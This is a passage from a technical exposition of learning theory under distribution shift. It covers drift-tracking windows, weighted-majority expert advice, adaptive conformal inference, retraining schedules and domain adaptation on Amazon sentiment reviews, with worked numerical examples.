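A hundred thousand examples from a fixed source would have brought the error down to 0.01. Because this source drifts, adding older examples to the most recent 13,600 does not improve the guarantee. Halving the error requires cutting the drift per example to an eighth, for instance by collecting examples eight times as often, and the best window then becomes four times as long.

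The same sum shows how much noisy labels increase the error. When some rule in the class is always right, it takes fewer examples to rule out bad rules, and the sampling error is only of order d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best window is then √(d/Δ), about 3,200 examples here, and the error is 2·√(dΔ), or about 0.6 percentage points.

Barve and Long proved that, in the general case, a learner can track drift at a rate of order e³/(d ln(1/e)) but not at any rate above order e³/d. A coin-tossing argument makes the upper limit plausible. Telling whether a coin favours heads or tails by a margin of e takes on the order of 1/e² tosses, so d separate coins take on the order of d/e². A source with drift rate Δ needs on the order of e/Δ steps to reverse the bias of every coin. If Δ is above order e³/d, this is fewer than d/e² steps, so the biases can reverse before the learner has identified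 them.

*Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment*, a 1998 technical report from the University of California, Santa Cruz, combines the two simpler cases by letting the target and the input distribution drift at once. It describes a general algorithm whose error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even when only one of the two drifts. For a related algorithm, it limits the average drift over a run of examples instead of the drift at each step.

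### Counting only the changes that matter

Total variation distance counts every change in the source, including changes that affect none of the rules under consideration. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced it with a discrepancy, the largest change in the expected loss of any rule in the class when one distribution replaces the other. They obtained the same cube-root rate, with Δ now limiting the discrepancy between successive distributions.

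In their example, the inputs are points in a rectangle two units wide. The old distribution spreads them evenly from height −1 up to height R, and the new one from −R up to 1. When R is 99, the two rectangles share only 2% of their area, so the total variation distance is 0.98. But suppose every rule in the class compares only the horizontal coordinate with a threshold. Two such rules disagree on a vertical stripe, which has the same probability under both distributions. If one of these rules also assigns the labels, the discrepancy is zero and the change does no harm.

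How much the discrepancy improves the bound depends on the class. In the earlier spam example, the total variation bound of 58 points was far larger than the filter's actual loss. But if the class includes a filter that trashes every message, that filter's risk falls from 68% to 10% as the share of spam rises from 32% to 90%. The discrepancy is then also 58 points, so the bound does not improve.

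Mohri and Muñoz Medina also defined a version of the discrepancy that an engineer can estimate from unlabelled inputs. It compares how often pairs of rules disagree with each other under the two distributions. It bounds the damage from drift only if a fixed rule in the class assigns the labels. In Rip's problem, the inputs never change distribution, so this version stays at zero however far the target moves.

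The paper uses the discrepancies to weight the successive rules that an online algorithm produces, giving less weight to rules from periods that differ more from the present. In simulated regression problems, this weighting had a lower error than averaging all the rules or only the last 100. The simulation supplied the true discrepancies, but in practice an engineer would have to estimate them, which requires many examples from each distribution. The paper suggests that this is realistic for spam, assuming the source hardly changes within a day.

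### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

The window formula requires a value for Δ, which owners of drifting data rarely have. A guess that is too cautious makes the algorithm leave out useful examples. If the owner in the example assumes a Δ of 0.000001 but the source isn't changing at all, the algorithm still uses only 13,600 examples. If a million were available, using all of them would reduce the sampling error to 0.003.

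*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) presents a way to choose the window from the data. The algorithm starts with the most recent example and tries to double the window repeatedly. Before going from r to 2r examples, it finds the rule whose average loss differs most between the two windows. If the difference is small enough to be sampling noise, the window doubles. Otherwise the algorithm stops and trains on the last r examples.

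For a yes-or-no classifier, the comparison reduces to an ordinary training problem. The algorithm flips the labels of the newer r examples, leaves the older r unchanged, and finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on the combined set. This rule is right about the old examples and wrong about the new ones as often as possible. If no rule in the class does much better than chance on the combined set, the source has not changed in any way that is relevant to the class.

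This procedure never estimates the drift rate, which often can't be estimated from only one example per distribution. Its guaranteed error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, apart from a small term that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length. When the source doesn't drift, the procedure does nearly as well as if it used all the data.

A learner with an adaptive window can also do better than one that knows Δ exactly. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a source whose labels flip back and forth on two small intervals, so that it changes by Δ at almost every step but is never more than Δ away from the current distribution. A learner that chooses its window from Δ alone has to allow for drift that accumulates, so its window is shorter than it needs to be for this source. The adaptive window keeps growing, and the error falls towards order Δ instead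 of stopping at order Δ^(1/3).

The guarantee's large constants limit its practical value. The proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, so the sampling error of 0.027 in the example above gives a bound of more than 0.5. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the paper doesn't test it on data. Comparing windows is also computationally hard for many classes, and using an approximation that may be off by a factor *a* weakens the guarantee by a factor of up to order *a*².

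### Abrupt changes of regime

Assuming a per-step limit on drift excludes sudden large changes, which do the most damage. If a stock market goes from calm to crisis overnight and the total variation distance between the two states is 0.5, the source has moved as far in one step as the drift rate in the example would allow in 500,000. Raising Δ to 0.5 to allow for the jump makes the bound useless, because 1.9·(dΔ)^(1/3) is then greater than 1.

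Learners can still cope with jumps if the jumps are rare. Kuh, Petsche and Rivest allowed the target to change arbitrarily, as long as targets last long enough on average. A sliding window of m examples contains only current labels once m examples have arrived after a change. If the target changes every 100,000 examples on average and the window holds 6,000, the window contains outdated labels at most 6% of the time. Kuh and colleagues therefore defined success at a randomly chosen moment, which allows the learner to fail immediately after each change.

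The adaptive window of Mazzetto and Upfal also covers jumps, since their theorem doesn't limit how much the distribution can change in a single step. After a large break, the guaranteed error is of order √(d/n), where n is the number of examples since the break. With d = 10 and constants ignored, getting back to an error of 0.04 takes about 6,000 new examples. In the first days of a crisis, that many new examples don't yet exist, whatever window the learner chooses.

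If the regimes recur, older data become useful again, but the learner then has to know how often each regime will occur. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, modelled an environment that switches at random between calm and crisis. Let π be the share of crisis in the training data and q the probability that a period of calm gives way to crisis at the next step. For any model in use during a calm period,

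risk at the next step − risk under the training mixture = (q − π) · (risk in crisis − risk in calm)

Suppose a model errs 5% of the time in calm periods and 25% of the time in crises. If crises make up 5% of the training data but have a 20% chance of occurring at the next step, the model's expected risk at that step is three percentage points higher than in training. This calculation assumes that every crisis resembles earlier ones, which is a strong assumption for financial markets.

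Poudel, an independent researcher, tested the idea in this preprint on 25 years of global equity indices. A penalty computed from the actual share of crisis in the deployment period had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the gap between training and deployment performance. This correlation is partly built in, because the penalty and the gap both depend on what happened in that period. A penalty estimated from the training data alone showed no significant correlation with the gap. The features could distinguish crisis from calm but could not reliably predict when a crisis would come.

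### Weighting old data

A window gives each example full weight until it drops out. In 1994, Helmbold and Long asked whether weights that decline gradually with age might do significantly better. Their water-truck argument limits the gain for halfspaces and hyperrectangles, since in the worst case no method can beat the window by more than a constant times a logarithm. Real data are usually easier than the worst case, so the question remained open in practice.

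Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derived the best weights for past data under one kind of change. They assume that trends, seasons and other predictable changes have already been accounted for, and that what remains is the sum of many small random disturbances. The expected error then grows with the mismatch between the next period and the weighted past, and with the sampling noise, which is lowest when the weights are spread over many examples. Three common practices are optimal in special cases. Pooling all the data is best when sampling noise dominates. When the shifts dominate, the best choice is either to rely mostly on the newest data or to let the weights decay exponentially, depending on how the disturbances persist.

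The RIDER method was tested on American yearbook portraits, where the task is to predict gender. The models were trained on pictures taken before 1970 and tested on later ones. Refitting the last layer of each network with the new weights raised the average accuracy for 10 of 11 training methods. With ordinary training, for instance, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. Some of the other gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. The published comparison is also between refitted networks and the originals, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from refitting.

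The results of the second test were less favorable to the method. Jeong and colleagues predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, which includes the financial crisis, and updated the model every week. RIDER clearly beat both equal weighting and training on only the last ten weeks. It showed no significant advantage over exponential decay (p = 0.57), and the weights it found looked much like exponential ones. With a half-life of nine weeks, which they used for illustration, a year-old observation counts about 2% as much as a new one. For this kind of data, a simple decay with a well-chosen half-life seems hard to improve on.

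### When to retrain

The theory so far lets the learner refit its rule after every example and ignores the expense, but companies have to pay for computing, data cleaning and checks each time they retrain. For a rough calculation, suppose that a deployed model's error rate grows by Δ with each example, relative to a freshly trained model, and that one retraining costs as much as c mistakes. Retraining every k examples then costs c/k per example, and the model's growing error adds kΔ/2 on average. The sum is lowest at k = √(2c/Δ), which is about 14,000 examples when c = 100 and Δ = 0.000001. If retraining becomes four times as expensive, the best interval doubles.

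Real models don't decay this steadily. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits a simple regression to the performance of a few past models on later data, and uses it to predict how both the current model and future replacements would do. The method then compares a pessimistic estimate (the 95th percentile) of the total cost with and without retraining, because forecasts from so little data are unreliable. Across a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets. An earlier cost-aware method did slightly better on the seventh, which concerns flight delays.

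A common alternative is to retrain whenever a statistical test detects a shift. Such detectors ignore the cost of retraining, so they produce the same schedule whether that cost is low or high. On electricity price data from New South Wales, one detector retrained once on average in both cases. When each retraining cost 90% as much as getting a whole period's predictions wrong, the detector's total cost was 3.27. The forecasting method almost never retrained and had a total cost of 2.69, compared with 2.68 for the best schedule in hindsight.

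When retraining cost 10% of that amount, the method did less well. It retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the hindsight schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. Regol and colleagues also give a limit on the number of retrainings worth paying for, which an owner can check before building any forecast. If each new model's error rate is within one percentage point of the previous model's on every period's data, no retraining pays for itself within eight periods at the higher price.

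## Prediction with expert advice, which assumes no distribution

Every bound on drift still assumes that some distribution generates each example. Researchers in online learning, also known as prediction with expert advice, drop this assumption. The learner has to cope with any sequence of examples, including one that an opponent designs to mislead it.

No learner can guarantee few mistakes on every sequence, because the opponent could choose each label by tossing a coin. The guarantees therefore limit the learner's regret, which Seldin describes as a comparison with the prediction rule from a restricted set that turns out best in hindsight.

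### A weighted vote

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) considers a learner who can consult N forecasters but doesn't know which are good. If one of them never errs, the learner can follow the majority of those that haven't yet erred. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining forecasters, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or three with ten forecasters. But if every forecaster errs, this method eventually eliminates all of them.

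The weighted-majority method reduces a forecaster's influence instead:

1. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1.
2. Each day, the learner adds up the weights behind each answer and predicts the answer with the larger total.
3. Once the outcome is known, the learner multiplies the weight of every forecaster who was wrong by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.

The table follows four forecasters for five days with β = 1/2. Each forecaster's current weight is in brackets.

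| Day | A | B | C | D | Weight for rain | Weight for dry | Learner | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain (1) | rain (1) | dry (1) | rain (1) | 3 | 1 | rain | dry |
| 2 | dry (0.5) | rain (0.5) | rain (1) | dry (0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | rain | rain |
| 3 | rain (0.25) | dry (0.5) | dry (1) | dry (0.25) | 0.25 | 1.75 | dry | dry |
| 4 | rain (0.125) | rain (0.5) | dry (1) | rain (0.25) | 0.875 | 1 | dry | dry |
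| 5 | dry (0.0625) | dry (0.25) | rain (1) | dry (0.125) | 1 | 0.4375 | rain | dry |

By day 4, C's good record has given it more weight than the other three forecasters combined, so it can outvote them. C is wrong on day 5 and loses half its weight, but it still has more than any other forecaster. The learner has made two mistakes and C, the best forecaster, has made one.

To bound the number of mistakes, Littlestone and Warmuth track the total weight. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most N · (3/4)^M. A forecaster with m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives

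M ≤ 2.41 · (m + log₂ N)

With ten forecasters, the best of whom is wrong on 100 days out of 1,000, the learner is wrong on at most 248.

A β closer to 1 brings the multiple of m down towards 2, but no method with predictable answers can go below 2. Suppose one forecaster always says rain and another always says dry. An opponent who can work out the learner's answer in advance chooses the opposite weather on each of 1,000 days. The learner is wrong every day, while one of the two forecasters is wrong on at most 500 days.

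### Randomising the vote

The randomised version avoids this problem by picking one forecaster each day with probability proportional to its weight and repeating that forecaster's answer. The opponent may know the weights but not which forecaster the learner will pick.

Write β as exp(−η), and let p be the learner's probability of a mistake on a given day, which is the share of the weight behind the wrong answer. The day's update multiplies the total weight by 1 − p(1 − exp(−η)). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this is at most exp(−ηp + η²/8). Over T days, if L is the expected number of mistakes, the total weight falls to at most N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8). The best forecaster, with m mistakes, still has a weight of exp(−ηm). Comparing the two gives

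L − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the two terms are equal and the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For N = 10 and T = 1,000, η is about 0.136 and β about 0.87. Each term of the bound is about 17, so the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best forecaster's by at most about 34. If the best forecaster is wrong on 100 days, the learner's expected total is at most about 134. The excess error rate is at most about 3.4 percentage points over 1,000 days and about a third of a point over 100,000 days. Consulting 100 forecasters instead of ten over 1,000 days raises the bound on excess mistakes only from about 34 to about 48.

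This derivation uses only the arithmetic of the weights and the learner's own randomness, so it requires no assumption about how the weather is generated.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A learner with small regret can still make many mistakes if every forecaster in the pool is bad. If the best of ten is wrong on 400 days out of 1,000, the bound guarantees only that the learner makes at most 434 mistakes. Regret also compares the learner with one fixed forecaster over the whole period. Suppose A is right for the first 500 days and wrong for the next 500, while B does the reverse. Each is wrong on half the days, so a learner who is also wrong about half the time has almost no regret, even though switching once from A to B would have avoided every mistake.

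Littlestone and Warmuth handled such switches by having the learner stop reducing a forecaster's weight once it falls below a set share of the total, so a forecaster who was bad early on can recover quickly. With ten forecasters, β = 1/2 and a threshold of 1% of the total, their bound allows at most 23 mistakes in any period during which some forecaster is perfect. The learner doesn't need to know how many such periods there are or when they begin. The bound on total mistakes depends on how often the best forecaster changes, however abrupt each change is.

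The regret bound also doesn't cover predictions made after the learner stops updating. If an engineer freezes the weights after day 1,000, the bound gives no guarantee for day 1,001. If the days were independent draws from one distribution, the engineer could pick one of the 1,000 days at random and keep using that day's weights. The expected risk on a new day would then be at most 3.4 points above that of the best forecaster. Theorists call this online-to-batch conversion, and it needs the fixed-distribution assumption.

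Finally, the learner has to find out the right answer after every prediction. A weather forecaster learns it automatically, but the owner of a spam filter would have to keep labelling every message.

### Thresholds on a line

The effect of a fixed source is clearer with infinite classes. Suppose a component breaks under any load above an unknown limit between 0 and 1, and the learner must predict whether it will survive a given load. The candidate rules are thresholds, which have a VC dimension of 1 because no threshold can predict that a lighter load breaks the component and a heavier one doesn't.

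This is easy when the loads are i.i.d. After 999 tests, the learner sets its threshold anywhere between the heaviest load the component survived and the lightest that broke it. It can misjudge a new load only if that load falls between these two, which would make it the closest of all 1,000 to the true limit on its side. All 1,000 loads come from the same source, so the new one is no more likely than any other to be the closest from above or the closest from below. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most 2 in 1,000.

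An opponent who chooses the loads can make every prediction wrong. The opponent starts with a load of 0.5 and declares the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. If the learner predicts a break, the opponent declares that the component survived, so the limit must be at least 0.5, and the next load is 0.75. Each round halves the interval that can contain the limit, but there is always a threshold that fits every outcome so far. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 mistakes, while the best threshold has made none. Randomising can at best halve the expected number of mistakes, because the opponent can always declare the outcome that the learner considered less likely.

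Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, set out the general theory behind this example. The opponent's strategy is a branching tree of questions in which every sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest such tree. Learners can drive the average regret to zero on every sequence if and only if this dimension is finite. It is never smaller than the VC dimension, and for thresholds it is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1.

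The opponent needs unlimited precision, though. If limits and loads come in steps of a millionth, there are about a million thresholds, and a learner that predicts with the majority of those still consistent with the tests makes at most 19 mistakes.

### Between a fixed source and an opponent

Most real data sources are neither i.i.d. nor adversarial, so Dawid and Tewari studied learning from an arbitrary random process, in which each example's distribution may depend on everything before it. They compared the learner's average loss under those changing distributions with that of the best fixed rule. A class is learnable under every process if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is the same condition as for adversarial data. For thresholds, some processes keep the expected excess loss at 1/8 or more, however long the sample.

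Dropping the assumption of a fixed source without replacing it with another restriction therefore makes learning as hard as it is against an opponent. The familiar method of choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes on the whole sample still works for every class that is learnable in this sense, although it can fail when the learner has to predict each case before seeing it.

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) restricted the input process instead of the class. He assumed that a fixed rule labels every input without noise, but allowed any rule. He then asked which input processes let a learner's long-run average loss approach zero as its training sample grows.

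His condition resembles Valiant's urn. If all possible inputs are divided into a finite or infinite list of types, the long-run share of inputs whose type is absent from the training sample must shrink to zero as the sample grows. This must hold for every such division. A source that produces the serial numbers 1, 2, 3, ... violates the condition, because every new input is of a new type and its label could be anything. Every stationary process satisfies it, and so do many processes whose frequencies never converge.

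Hanneke proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning to succeed when labels stop after training. He also found that a single method that keeps learning from unlabelled inputs succeeds under every process that meets the condition, but that no single method that freezes its model after training can do so when the inputs form a continuum.

This theory doesn't cover concept shift or say how fast the loss falls. An engineer also can't check the condition from data. Hanneke showed that, with infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process allows learning, even with unlimited data.

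Stronger assumptions give a rate at which the learner's average excess risk falls. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (Hanneke and Yang, 2015) assumes that dependence between examples fades with time and that the total drift over T examples grows more slowly than T. The learner's total excess risk, even measured against the best rule for each moment, then also grows more slowly than T. If the dependence fades very fast and the total drift grows like √T, the average excess risk per prediction falls roughly like T^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many examples.

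### Prediction sets that correct themselves

Conformal inference is a popular way to attach a margin of error to a model's predictions. An engineer sets aside some past cases, measures how far the model was from the truth on each, and finds the distance that 90% of them stay within. The prediction for a new case is the set of values within that distance of the model's output. This set contains the true value about 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Exchangeability holds for i.i.d. cases but generally fails when the source shifts.

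Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this condition with a one-line correction. Let α be the target rate of misses, here 10%, and let errₜ be 1 if the set at step t misses the true value and 0 otherwise. Instead of always using the distance that covers 90% of past cases, their method uses the one that covers a share 1 − αₜ, and then updates

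αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With their step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, which narrows it. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which is the intended ratio of hits to misses.

Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses can differ from its target only by as much as αₜ has moved, divided by γ. But αₜ can't move far. Once it falls below 0, the method outputs a set containing every possible value, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses. It follows that, for any data whatever,

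|share of misses over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. For 1,000 trading days, about four years, the bound is 18.1 percentage points, so the share of misses could be anything from 0 to 28.1%. Guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 trading days, or roughly 72 years. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the width of the sets vary more from day to day.

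A method can have exactly the right average coverage and still fail for a long stretch. Suppose volatility keeps falling and the method covers the true value for 800 days in a row, which raises αₜ from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the sets narrow. Volatility then climbs for 100 days, and the method misses every day, bringing αₜ down to 0.05. After 100 more hits, αₜ is back at 0.1. Coverage over the 1,000 days is exactly 90%, but all the misses fall within one stretch of nearly five months, when the user most needs the sets to be right.

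High coverage doesn't mean the prediction sets are informative either. A method that outputs every possible value on nine days out of ten and an empty set on the tenth has 90% coverage.

In practice the method did much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting a standard financial model each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They reported that it performed well on all 12, and displayed four on which the non-adaptive version clearly failed. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from independent 10% misses, including during the 2008 financial crisis for Fannie Mae. But they averaged coverage over 500-day windows, and 20 consecutive misses would be only 4% of a window.

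Other methods for handling shift require more information about it than *Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2021) does. Gibbs and Candès describe one that reweights past cases to match the new inputs, which requires pure covariate shift and an accurate estimate of how the inputs have changed. Another widens the sets enough to cover every deployment distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that methods based on limited departures from exchangeability no longer apply when shifts are arbitrary and unknown, and that the 2021 method then offers a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the stream. It lists several extensions of that method, and Gibbs and Candès produced one in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022).

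One way to choose the step size γ is to use expert advice. An engineer can run ten copies of the method with different values of γ, treat them as ten forecasters, and weight them by a loss that penalises both misses and needlessly wide sets.

### Generalization without probability

Regret bounds and adaptive sets both depend on continual feedback. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, consider a model that an engineer trains once and then applies to new data. They object that nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution. Their bounds compare two actual datasets instead:

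loss on new data ≤ loss on old data + dissimilarity of the two datasets

One of their results concerns the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Suppose every message is a point at most 1 unit from the origin, and a boundary through the origin separates 1,000 messages perfectly, with a margin of 0.2 on each side. If we remove each message in turn, retrain the machine on the other 999, and test it on the one removed, it makes at most (1/0.2)² = 25 mistakes in the 1,000 tests. This holds for any such messages, wherever they came from. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had proved the inequality for i.i.d. data by 1974, but the argument holds without that assumption.

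The 25 mistakes describe only the messages the engineer already has. To draw a conclusion about message 1,001, the engineer again needs an assumption like a fixed distribution. If all the messages are i.i.d., a removed message can stand in for a new one, so the leave-one-out result bounds the risk. Raginsky and Recht show that this bound matches the best possible rate.

They acknowledge that any claim about new data requires some assumption about what those data are. They also concede that their approach doesn't reproduce every kind of bound. For example, some proofs of uniform convergence depend on symmetries that exist only if the data are random.

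A small case shows where the assumption enters. Score each message on two features, one for an English spam word and one for a Danish one, and let the model add up the two scores with a weight for each. The training set is a single English message with scores (1, 0) and a label of 1. Among the weights that fit it exactly, the model takes the smallest, (1, 0). A Danish message then arrives with scores (0, 1). For models that fit their training data exactly, Raginsky and Recht bound the squared error on new data by

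D² · (size of the smallest weights that fit old and new data − size of the smallest weights that fit the old data)

where size means the sum of the squared weights. D measures how far the new inputs lie from anything the old inputs determine, and here it is 1. If the Danish message has a label of 1, the smallest weights that fit both messages are (1, 1), with a size of 2, so the bound is 1 · (2 − 1) = 1. The model predicts 0 for the Danish message, so its squared error is also exactly 1.

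The bound is exact because it already contains the label the model was supposed to predict. The engineer can calculate D from the unlabelled message, but not the size of the weights that fit both messages. To use the bound in advance, the engineer must assume that weights of some limited size will fit both past and future messages. This replaces the fixed distribution with an assumption about how future inputs will be labelled, which the old data can't confirm.

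## Sentiment classifiers moved from one product category to another

A company that wants to classify customer reviews as positive or negative rarely has labelled reviews for every kind of product. It can instead train a classifier on a category that has labels and use it on one that doesn't. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) measured how much accuracy this loses. Its data became a standard benchmark for domain adaptation, the study of learning when most or all of the labels come from P but the model has to work under Q.

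The data were Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Reviews with more than three stars counted as positive and those with fewer than three as negative. Each category had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, split into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing, along with several thousand unlabelled reviews. The classifier was linear, adding up a weight for every word and every pair of adjacent words. Half the labelled reviews in each category were positive, so there was no label shift, and any accuracy lost when the classifier moves between categories comes from differences in what reviewers write and in what their words imply.

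| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy if trained on the test category | Accuracy without adaptation | Points lost | Accuracy with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVDs → books | 80.4% | 72.8% | 7.6 | 79.7% |
| Electronics → books | 80.4% | 70.7% | 9.7 | 75.4% |
| Kitchen → books | 80.4% | 70.9% | 9.5 | 68.6% |
| Books → DVDs | 82.4% | 77.2% | 5.2 | 75.8% |
| Electronics → DVDs | 82.4% | 70.6% | 11.8 | 76.2% |
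| Kitchen → DVDs | 82.4% | 72.7% | 9.7 | 76.9% |
| Books → electronics | 84.4% | 70.8% | 13.6 | 75.9% |
| DVDs → electronics | 84.4% | 73.0% | 11.4 | 74.1% |
| Kitchen → electronics | 84.4% | 82.7% | 1.7 | 86.8% |
| Books → kitchen | 87.7% | 74.5% | 13.2 | 78.9% |
| DVDs → kitchen | 87.7% | 74.0% | 13.7 | 81.4% |
| Electronics → kitchen | 87.7% | 84.0% | 3.7 | 85.9% |

The categories form two clusters, books with DVDs and electronics with kitchen appliances. Moving a classifier within a cluster lowers its accuracy by 4.6 points on average, while moving it to the other cluster lowers it by 11.6.

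### How adaptation recovered some of the loss

The last column shows the results of structural correspondence learning, a method that Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, had introduced a year earlier. It uses unlabelled reviews from both categories to work out which words play the same role in each:

1. The engineer picks "pivots", which are expressions that are common in both categories and strongly related to the labels in the training category, such as "highly recommended" or "don't waste".
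2. For each pivot, a linear model learns to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs in it. This step needs no sentiment labels.
3. A matrix factorisation finds the main patterns shared by these models, so that words which predict the same pivots end up close together.
4. The classifier trains on the labelled reviews with these patterns as extra features.

In book reviews, "predictable" tends to appear with "don't waste", as "leaking" does in reviews of kitchen products. A classifier that uses this shared association, and has learned from labelled book reviews that "predictable" is negative, will also treat "leaking" as negative in a blender review, even if no labelled review contained the word.

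Adaptation cut the average loss from about nine points to just under six. Also using 50 labelled reviews from the new category to correct bad correspondences cut the loss by 46%. Gains varied, and in two of the twelve pairs (kitchen to books, and books to DVDs) the adapted classifier did worse than the original. With only 400 test reviews, the standard error of each accuracy is about two points, so some of the small differences in the table may be due to chance. Chance probably also explains why a classifier trained on kitchen reviews beat one trained on electronics reviews at judging electronics reviews.

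Accuracy on this benchmark has since risen a great deal. HyperAI's leaderboard *Sentiment Analysis On Multi Domain Sentiment* lists average accuracies of 78% to 83% for several later methods and more than 90% for one that further trains a language model on unlabelled reviews from the new category. The last figure is higher than any classifier in the 2007 experiment achieved even in its own category. But a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of other text, so the labelled reviews are no longer its only source of information about the new category.

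### A bound on the risk in the new category

Several of the same researchers developed a theory of when such a transfer can work. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved that every classifier in a class H satisfies

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + ½D + λ

D measures how much the input distributions differ on the sets where two rules in H disagree. Each pair of rules disagrees on some set of inputs, and the probability of that set may differ between P and Q. D is twice the largest such difference over all pairs, so ½D lies between 0 and 1. The unlabelled version of the discrepancy compares pairs of rules in the same way. λ measures how well a single rule can classify both categories. It is the smallest value, over all rules in H, of a rule's risk under P plus its risk under Q.

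The proof is short. Let g be the rule that achieves λ, and f the classifier in use:

1. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or f and g disagree. So the risk of f under Q is at most the risk of g under Q plus the probability under Q that they disagree.
2. By the definition of D, that probability is at most ½D higher than the probability under P that they disagree.
3. Whenever f and g disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So the probability under P that they disagree is at most the risk of f under P plus the risk of g under P.
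4. Adding these up gives the risk of f under P, plus ½D, plus the two risks of g, which sum to λ.

An engineer can estimate the first term from labelled reviews in the training category. The second needs only unlabelled reviews, because checking whether two rules disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. If H has a finite VC dimension, a moderate sample from each category is enough to estimate it. The total variation distance can't be estimated this way, because hardly any review appears twice, so two samples look completely different even if they come from the same source.

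Finding the worst pair of rules is computationally hard, so in practice engineers train a classifier to tell the two categories apart. If its error rate is ε on equal numbers of reviews from each, the set of inputs it assigns to the first category is more probable in that category than in the second by 1 − 2ε. This difference is 0 at an error rate of 50% and 1 when the classifier separates the categories perfectly. Blitzer and colleagues used a measure of this kind in the Amazon experiment. It was low within each cluster, high between clusters, and well correlated with the accuracy lost. They suggested using it to decide which categories to label. With a budget for two, for example, it makes sense to choose one from each cluster.

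The bound is often useless as a numerical guarantee. The classifier trained and tested on kitchen reviews had an error rate of 12.3%. Suppose a linear rule can tell kitchen reviews from book reviews with 5% error, which seems plausible since book reviews mention plots and kitchen reviews mention lids. Then ½D is at least 0.9, and the bound on the error for books is above 100% even before adding λ, while the actual error was 29.1%. The bound is this loose because the divergence covers every pair of rules, including pairs that disagree about words unrelated to sentiment.

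### Why λ needs labels

Estimating λ requires the risk of g under Q, which depends on labels the engineer doesn't have. A pure concept shift, such as kitchen customers starting to use every word in the opposite sense, can leave the unlabelled reviews and D unchanged while λ rises to nearly 1. In practice, people assume λ is small because they expect that a competent reader could judge both categories by the same standards. The assumption is often reasonable for product reviews, but it comes from knowledge about language rather than from the sample.

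Ben-David and colleagues also analysed a learner that has a few labelled reviews from the new category and minimises a weighted mix of its empirical risks on the two labelled samples. With m labelled reviews from the new category alone, the sampling error is of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension. Once m exceeds about d/A², where A = ½D + λ, this error is smaller than A, and the guarantee is best if the learner ignores the old category completely. With d = 100 and A = 0.1, the threshold is around 10,000 labelled reviews, ignoring constants. Below that, the old reviews can still help.

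### Reweighting under covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs changes, the engineer can sometimes correct the empirical risk directly. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) analysed this approach in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-likelihood Function*. It gives each training example x the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

and minimises the weighted average loss. Averaging w(x) times the loss under P multiplies each input's loss by P(x) · Q(x)/P(x), which is Q(x), so the result is the risk under Q.

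Suppose 90% of the training reviews are about books and 10% about kitchen appliances, but the classifier will be used on equal numbers of each. Each book review gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each kitchen review a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a classifier errs on 10% of book reviews and 25% of kitchen reviews, its ordinary empirical risk is 11.5%. The weighted risk is 0.9 × 0.56 × 10% + 0.1 × 5 × 25%, or about 17.5%, which is its risk in deployment.

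The correction makes the estimate noisier because half the total weight now rests on a tenth of the data. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

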